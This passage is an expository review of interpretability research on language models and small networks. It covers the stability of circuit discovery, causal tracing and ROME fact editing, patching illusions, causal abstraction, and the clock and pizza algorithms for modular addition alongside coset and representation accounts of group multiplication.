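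Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that it often doesn't. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion weights, on the indirect-object task and two others. They made 100 new datasets by drawing inputs at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index (intersection over union), which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

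The average overlap was 0.56, which is what two circuits with 100 connections each would have if they shared about 72. Newly generated datasets gave an average of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

Part of the variation is real, since a connection can matter more on one sentence than on another. In GPT-2 small, the effects had a standard deviation of about half their average even when measured without approximation. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

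The choice of settings also mattered. For the indirect-object task in one of the Llama models, one variant of the method found a circuit whose overlap with the most typical one was only 0.07. The two circuits had nine and six connections and shared just one. However, both disagreed with the model's answer on 69% of inputs. The result therefore shows that the method can be unreliable, but not how stable a circuit would be if it did reproduce the model's behavior.

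Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which more data can't fix. If the circuits differ only because the scores are noisy, more data or a better method will help.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, showed that a better method helps. The standard method, which uses integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps and multiplies the average by the activation's total change. Their method multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, when the gradient is 2, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, when the gradient is 10. The standard score is 1 × (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The new score is 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.8, which is how much the output changed in this example. In tests on four models, circuits from different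 samples overlapped at least as much under the new method as under the old one, and often more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so the gain in stability didn't come from picking irrelevant connections.

Wu and colleagues also explain the extreme scores that worried Miller and colleagues. They found that the worst scores tend to occur where the model itself has almost no preference, because the score divides by that preference. In the earlier example, the circuit was off by 1 on the second sentence and scored 300%. The same error on the first sentence, 3 instead of 4, would have given a score of 75%. The absolute errors tended to be larger on inputs where the model's preference was strong and the percentages looked fine. This explains the outliers well, but it doesn't help with the choice of ablation, which shifts the score even when researchers average before dividing.

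Rephrasing a task can change the circuit found for it. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each input, the circuits grouped by sentence template. On a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, GPT-2 small had two groups of templates whose circuits shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. The same pattern appeared in the models that OpenAI trained with mostly zero weights to make their circuits simpler.

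### Different connections, same computation

Wu and colleagues infer from a lack of overlap that the model works differently on different templates. Makou and colleagues show that this inference can fail. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. They kept the task the same but drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. They searched for circuits three times in each of these five conditions, in five Pythia models.

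The circuits looked specialized. Those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index, and larger models had more connections that appeared in only one condition. But in the three largest models, even circuits from the same band overlapped by less than 0.5 on average.

To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the extra connections were specialized for rare words, they should help mainly with rare words, but their benefit in the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as in their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable circuits, and that small differences in the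 data determine which one.

One result seems to conflict with this. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the rarer-word circuits had more connections, including most of those in the common-word circuits. In a second task, the rarer-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry did not appear, which supports this explanation.

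A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same test detected the difference, but it could still miss specialization within a component or at particular tokens because it treats each connection as a whole.

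They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But Miller and colleagues had found that ablating individual connections gave the higher score for the indirect-object circuit. Although the two studies used different measures and circuits, their opposite results mean that no simple correction will convert one kind of score into the other.

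### One circuit for two mechanisms

A faithful circuit can also combine unrelated mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks in one dataset, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, so the model evidently solves them differently. A single circuit found from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, where the circuit found from the box task alone scored 0.60. Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from one task's circuit or the other's, and 28% were in both, but its scores alone would give no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

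Rai and colleagues then asked whether this happens within a single task. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones or adding a third person. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, counting a transfer as failed only if the score dropped by more than the noise. Among 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one for 86, and in neither for 7. For the indirect-object task, the figures were 3, 14 and 4. In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in both directions for none of the seven pairs.

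The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. When a circuit transfers only one way, the larger mechanism may include the smaller, or the two may partly overlap. The amount of overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer at all.

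These results are compatible with those of Makou and colleagues, who changed the words of the task but kept its form. Circuits with different connections can do the same thing when the form is fixed, while changing the form can bring in a different mechanism. Researchers can tell these cases apart by running each circuit on the other's inputs, but not by counting shared connections.

Rai and colleagues used circuits from an automatic search rather than the 26 heads, so they did not show that those heads fail on passive sentences. But all 15 of the original templates involve two people and an active verb. The evidence for the circuit therefore covers only how GPT-2 small handles sentences of that kind, and extending the explanation to three people or to the passive would need its own test.

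## Facts located by intervention: effects that do not identify a mechanism

Researchers also use activation patching to look for where a model stores a piece of knowledge. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", so its weights must link the landmark to the city. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed a location for that link and changed the model's answer by editing the weights there. The edit's success is weaker evidence for that location than it seems, because later experiments showed that such edits often work even in places that don't hold the fact.

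### Tracing a fact

Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model on the same sentence:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
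3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one layer and one token.

The effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Suppose the noise lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.02, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.38. The effect is 0.36, which is 40% of the 0.90 drop caused by the noise.

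Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points, a strong effect that was a new finding. Activations at the end of the sentence also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to answer there.

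The effect came mainly from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Restoring their output at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers also froze the MLP layers in their corrupted state while restoring earlier activations. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, so their information seems to reach the answer through the MLP layers above them. Freezing the attention layers made much less difference.

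Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers work like a memory that takes in a representation of the subject and outputs facts about it, which attention heads later copy to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact

To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats part of an MLP layer as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the end of the subject form a key k, and a matrix of weights W turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer outputs. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", then change the weights so that the same key produces it. The simplest such change is

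W_new = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose W turns the key (1, 0) into (1, 3) and the key (0, 1) into (2, 4), and the researcher wants (5, 3) for the first key. The edit adds (4, 0) to that key's output and doesn't change the output for (0, 1), because the two keys are orthogonal. The output for a key that overlaps with the edited one, such as (1, 1), also changes. ROME adjusts the formula to the keys that usually occur, to disturb other facts as little as possible.

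The researchers edited 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. In one example, they edited the model to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model then generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

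They also repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits generalized best at the last token of the subject, with a peak at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Editing where the fact is not

That comparison used averages over many facts, which can agree even if tracing gives no information about any particular fact. Suppose tracing places one fact at layer 4 and another at layer 8, while edits to both work best at layer 6. The average traced location is also layer 6, so tracing appears to predict the best layer to edit exactly, even though it was wrong for both facts.

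Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it reproduced correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit, but edits within that range still worked.

For each fact and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered, restoring five neighboring layers at a time. They compared it with the success of a ROME edit at that layer:

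rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. If edits work best where the model stores the fact, the tracing result and the rewrite score should rise together. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

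The correlation could be low partly because ROME's scores varied little. They averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But the researchers got similar results with other measures of success, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and editing methods whose scores varied more.

They also tried four other kinds of edit, in case tracing was a better guide to those. Knowing where a fact is might help with erasing it, for example, or with raising the probability the model assigns to it. The edit most like tracing gave the model a noisy subject and changed the weights until it produced the right answer anyway. Across all combinations of task and editing method, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer did alone. The relationship was clearest for the edit designed to resemble tracing, but even there the choice of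 layer mattered far more.

These results refute the claim that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit. They also undermine the reverse inference that a successful edit confirms where the fact was stored. They don't refute the tracing results themselves. Restoring an activation at the end of the subject does bring back the answer, so the activation carries information about the fact. Hase and colleagues think that finding where information is during a run is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights will have the desired effect.

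The evidence is also consistent with the conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact. If that is true, an edit should work in any of those layers, so a successful edit in one layer can't show which layer stored the original fact. All of this evidence comes from short English prompts and from models with at most 6 billion weights.

### A patch that opens a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a mechanism that could explain why edits work in the wrong place. They were studying a finer kind of patching. Instead of replacing a whole activation, the researcher chooses a direction, which is a particular mixture of its numbers, and replaces only the amount of the activation that lies along it. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is the amount of an activation along v, then

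patched activation = original + (p_source − p_original)v

This is useful because networks often seem to represent a concept as a mixture of many neurons rather than a single one. But it can produce an effect that no part of the mixture could produce by itself.

Imagine a layer whose activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if a certain name comes first in the sentence and −1 if it comes second, but no later part of the network uses it. The second number can change the answer, but it is 0 on every sentence. A researcher patches from a sentence with the activation (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0):

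| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | None |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
| Amount along the diagonal | (0, 1) | Changes it |

Along the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), the source has 0.71 and the original has −0.71. The difference is 1.41, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1). The second number is now 1, which never happens when the network runs normally. The information about the sentence came from the first number, which Makelov and colleagues call the disconnected component, and the effect on the answer came through the second, which they call the dormant component.

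This can happen in real MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to a token's representation, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

The researchers looked for the effect in the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 small, the layer-8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers, which use that signal. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds directions by training, to look for a direction in this MLP's activations that would make the model switch names when patched. They ran the same search in the token's residual stream after layer 8, which should contain the signal.

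The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names, as an average percentage. At 100%, the patched model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the other name, as intended.

| Patch | MLP layer | Running list |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

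In the running list, the direction worked about as well without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole activation had a similar effect. In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole activation made the model slightly more confident of its original answer. The researchers tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so the result doesn't come from memorized examples. They also found an effective direction, stronger than the first, after giving the MLP layer random weights, so that direction's effect can't reflect anything the layer had learned.

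They expect the same thing in most MLP layers between two parts of a network that communicate through the running list. Such a layer receives the signal, so some mixture of its neurons will vary with the signal, and another will be able to affect the answer.

They then tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patching a single direction in an MLP layer could make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing.

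A ROME edit works much like such a patch. Both add a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled according to how much of the activation lies along one direction. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME edits with an intervention on one direction. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, the rewrite score fell below 0.001.

This would explain the findings of Hase and colleagues, because an edit can open a dormant route in a layer whether or not the layer stores the fact. An edit is meant to change the model, so it can use any route that works, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer. The researchers did not show that every successful edit works this way, and they judged the edits mainly by the rewrite score, without checking whether related facts changed as they should.

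### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling these effects illusions. Some of them had developed DAS, the method they were defending. They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later parts of the network ignore, and that patches often use this variation. In their view, such effects are "simply facts about how networks work".

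Their main argument concerns a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it always outputs x. Because the second number is always 0, the output normally comes from the third. If a researcher patches the third number from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the output becomes 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two numbers instead gives the activation (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues call the third number the faithful direction and the diagonal the illusory one.

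Wu and colleagues applied the test from the GPT-2 experiments to the faithful direction by removing its disconnected part. The faithful direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part is disconnected because it has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5. The faithful direction therefore loses most of its effect and, by this test, counts as an illusion too.

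But this result depends on the length of the remaining direction. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, so the faithful direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but it removes the loss. The illusory diagonal also passes. Only one direction in the activation affects the network's single output, and removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves that same direction. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test works in a larger one.

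Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in their small network are artificial, because the illusory direction looks faithful if the same activations are described with different axes. They also raised a harder problem with the two-number example, where the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) both vary with the order of the names and their effects on the answer cancel out. One could say that the layer does nothing, or that it sends two opposite signals and the patch disturbs one of them. No experiment on the whole layer can distinguish these descriptions.

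They prefer the first for two reasons. It would be strange if nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contained signals that canceled almost exactly, and the effect doesn't require the layer to have learned anything. These are good reasons, but they depend on the assumption that attention heads and MLP layers are the right units for explaining a network. The researchers acknowledge that the word "illusory" is much harder to defend without this assumption.

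Wu and colleagues also questioned the size of the effect. The MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also remove about half of a logit difference, without any visible change in behavior. But GPT-2 small's probabilities are rarely so close to even on this task. Removing 46.7% of its average logit difference would lower the odds in favor of the right name from more than 30:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. That is a substantial effect for one layer, although it would not have misled a researcher who insisted on changed answers.

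The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction may only produce the other fact's answer, and Wu and colleagues expect that it would not generalize. The experiment still shows that a patch can change an answer without revealing where the fact is stored, but it doesn't show how often a properly tested direction would be misleading.

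The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the indirect-object task, patching in the running list after layer 8 changed about 70% of answers and patching in the MLP layer changed 4%, close to the original figures. They are right that the effects are real, and it may be worth studying them. But whether or not one calls them illusions, these effects don't show that the network uses the patched direction when it runs normally, which is what readers will usually conclude. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the running list, which every update to a token must pass through, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

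### Any network, any algorithm

DAS is a method from causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. The researcher looks for a map between the network's activations and the steps of an algorithm, such as "find out which name came first, then choose the one that isn't repeated". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions that change the output as the algorithm predicts. At 100%, the network behaves like the algorithm under every intervention the researcher tried.

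The result depends on what kinds of map are allowed. DAS permits only linear maps, which in effect choose new axes for the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some reversible function maps any network perfectly to any algorithm.

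One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activation and assign the value the algorithm would have computed at that step. Another assumption is that each output the network might need to give has an activation that produces it. After an exchange, the map can select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, but the map is then doing the computation attributed to the network.

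This also happened in the paper's experiments. On a task about whether pairs of objects are equal, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. On the indirect-object task, they reached 100% on language models with random weights, and they also worked on the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. A model can score well without being able to do the task because accuracy is measured only on runs in which the researcher has changed the activations.

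Flexible maps can also hide real differences. In the original DAS experiments on the equality task, the first layer was easier to match to the algorithm than later layers, but this pattern disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more powerful maps.

They call the resulting problem a dilemma. Linear maps avoid the trivial result, but growing evidence suggests that networks store some information in ways that linear maps miss. More flexible maps could find that information but could also find an algorithm the network doesn't implement. Nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow.

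Wu and colleagues argue that a network can implement more than one algorithm, as with the small network above, which one can describe as copying its input in two different ways. Two correct descriptions of the same computation are not a problem for causal abstraction. But this defence doesn't apply to a random network that can't do the task, because there is no successful computation for the algorithm to describe.

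As the Pythia models learned, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may contain information about the network even when the accuracy doesn't. It may therefore be better to report the accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, next to the accuracy of the same maps on a random network. A large gap with a simple map would be good evidence, but linearity alone is not enough, because the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP layer were linear, including the one they found after randomizing the layer's weights.

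### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu see a common error in such cases, which they sum up as "validation is not identification". A validation measure, such as the effect of a patch, identifies a mechanism only if no other mechanism would have produced the same result. To identify a mechanism by activation patching, researchers must therefore assume that the patch doesn't open a dormant route, that they have found all the components that matter, and that the measure captures the behavior in question.

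In econometrics, researchers who claim that one thing caused another are expected to state the assumptions the claim depends on. One proposal, borrowed from this practice, is that interpretability papers should include a numbered list of such assumptions. Researchers should then test each assumption, work out how their conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.

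Their audit of ten papers found that none had a section on assumptions, although six discussed some of their assumptions. In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and also found no such section. However, the coders read only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue. An abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section, so the second result is weak evidence about the full papers.

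In the second audit, an estimated 19 to 26 of the 30 papers also used a validation measure in place of an argument for identification, depending on how one settles the coders' many disagreements. The coders' agreement on this question was 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26. Lin and Liu think this low agreement supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. It could equally mean that abstracts are the wrong place to look, or that the coding rules were unclear.

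Lin and Liu discuss the objection that researchers would fill the proposed new section with boilerplate. To prevent this, they would ask reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict. For ROME, one such assumption would be that an edit succeeds only in a layer that already stores the fact. Meng and colleagues had partly tested this by comparing layers on average, and the comparison seemed to support it. A year later, Hase and colleagues compared layers for each fact separately, which was enough to show that the assumption was unsafe.

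## Modular addition and group multiplication: rival explanations and proofs

Some of the most detailed explanations of neural networks are of very small ones, trained on tasks that mathematicians fully understand. Researchers can run such a network on every possible input, so they can check an explanation without leaving any input untested. Even so, different teams have explained the same kind of network differently.

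One of these tasks is modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one attention layer and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon memorized those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

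### Adding by rotation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w is 360° × k/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

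On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, w is 30°. To add 10 and 3, the angles are 300° and 90°, with cosines of 0.5 and 0 and sines of −0.87 and 1. The identities give

cos(w(10 + 3)) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(w(10 + 3)) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1, so the sum has wrapped around the clock without a separate step.

The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a single circle is imprecise because nearby wrong answers also score highly. With 113 numbers and k = 1, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. So the network uses several circles with different frequencies and adds up the scores. In the main network, k was 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right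 answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

### The evidence for the clock

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights, activations and outputs. The lists of numbers representing the inputs contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any notable degree, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into logits had almost all their strength in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations. Most neurons (433 of 512) also followed a simple formula with a single frequency.

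The formula also predicted the outputs. The network produces 113 logits for each pair of inputs, more than 1.4 million in all, and a weighted sum of five cosine terms explained 95% of their variation.

The researchers then tried ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing all the others at once lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that they were only noise. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability.

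They also used the explanation to study training. From about pass 1,400, the network's performance on its training data depended increasingly on the five frequencies, but its accuracy on new pairs did not jump until thousands of passes later. The mechanism had formed gradually, and the jump came as the network lost its memorized answers. Barez and colleagues report that a related account, in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one, correctly predicted two other patterns in training.

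Few explanations have this much support, but many of these tests check whether the network uses certain frequencies, which a different algorithm could also use.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such an algorithm in networks trained to add modulo 59. They call the algorithm above the clock, and the new one the pizza. The pizza also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The two algorithms score an answer c differently:

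clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it |cos 15°| = 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only |cos 105°| = 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is near the center. For exact opposites, such as 4 and 10, the midpoint is the center and every answer scores zero. The network makes up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

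Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. One compares how the logit responds to small changes in each input's representation. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two representations, so the same change to either has the same effect, whereas the clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The researchers compute the logit's gradient for each input and measure how closely the two gradients point in the same direction, with 100% meaning identical directions.

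The other measurement uses the fact that only the pizza's score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same difference) / (spread among all pairs)

Spread here means the standard deviation of the right answer's logit. If the logit depended entirely on the difference, the result would be 0.

| Network | Gradient similarity | Distance irrelevance |
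|---|---|---|
| Standard attention (clock) | 33% | 0.85 |
| Constant attention (pizza) | 99% | 0.17 |

The network in the second row gives every input the same attention, so it can't use attention to multiply. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits. The clock formula still explained about 75%, which might have looked like a good result without the pizza formula for comparison.

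When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Their results therefore show that the explanation of the original network, which had standard attention, doesn't carry over to every network that performs the task perfectly, but they don't refute it for the original network. Many of their networks did not arrange the numbers in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met their strict criterion for a circle, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the rest used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later detailed analysis.

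*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks with these differences all share a more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In the network, each frequency similarly narrows down the answer, and several frequencies together identify it. This is compatible with the difference between clock and pizza, which concerns how the network computes each frequency's contribution.

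Researchers can also struggle to see a pattern because they have arranged the data in the wrong order. An earlier study of networks trained on modular multiplication found that they used all frequencies, with no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a network that multiplies by using the clock to add exponents. Modulo 7, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so 2 × 4 = 3⁶ = 1, and the network only has to add the exponents 2 and 4. Someone who lists the numbers in their usual order, rather than by exponent, will miss this.

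Language models may use yet another method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that a Llama model with 8 billion weights reuses one base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. The model apparently doesn't need a separate 12-position clock to find the month six months after August.

### Matrices or cosets?

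Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Two rearrangements are combined by doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine elements of several groups and proposed that the networks all use a generalized version of the clock. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations. For S₅, the simplest useful representation is the sign, which is 1 for a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 for one made of an odd number. S₅ also has a standard representation, which uses 4-by-4 matrices.

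In this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged and has the largest possible trace. When the matrices are rotations, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

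For S₅, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the main network's logits. Using only those traces lowered the loss by 70%. The weights also contained the representations, and the matrices ρ(ab) could be recovered almost exactly from the neurons' activations. The directions for ρ(ab) accounted for only about 11% of the activity of the neurons devoted to the standard representation, but ablating them raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while ablating the other directions made no difference. Results were similar for seven groups and two network designs.

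Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to most neurons took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. For example, all the rearrangements that move the object in position 1 to position 5 form a coset.

A neuron can detect this coset without multiplying any matrices. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object from position 1 to position j, and the second moves whatever is in position i to position 5. Together they move the object from position 1 to position 5 only if i = j. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first rearrangement, with a different number for each j. From the second, it receives the negative of the number for i, so the two inputs cancel only when i = j.

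The neuron outputs zero for negative totals too, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. If both output zero, the combined rearrangement moves the object from position 1 to position 5. Repeating this check for all 25 pairs of positions identifies the answer.

Across 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects, more than 99% of neurons showed this kind of pattern to some degree. Removing the neurons that didn't left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Stander and colleagues also tested predictions about what should break the mechanism:

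| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs to the neurons | 100% |
| Reverse the signs of one input | 0% |
| Exchange the representations of the first and second elements | 1% |
| Make the neurons output absolute values | 100% |

The last result is the most surprising, because the change also lowered the loss. The drop makes sense if the neurons test whether their inputs cancel, since the absolute value of the inputs' sum is zero only when they do. Stander and colleagues argue that the representation account doesn't predict this result.

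### Why both explanations fit

Much of the evidence couldn't distinguish the explanations, because cosets and representations are mathematically related. Suppose a network scores each answer by counting how many of the five objects that answer puts in the same position as the right answer does. The trace in the standard representation is this count minus 1. An answer that matches the right one on two objects has a count of 2 and a trace of 1, while the right answer has a count of 5 and a trace of 4. Counting matches and computing the trace therefore rank the answers in the same order, so finding that the logits follow the trace doesn't show that the network multiplied matrices.

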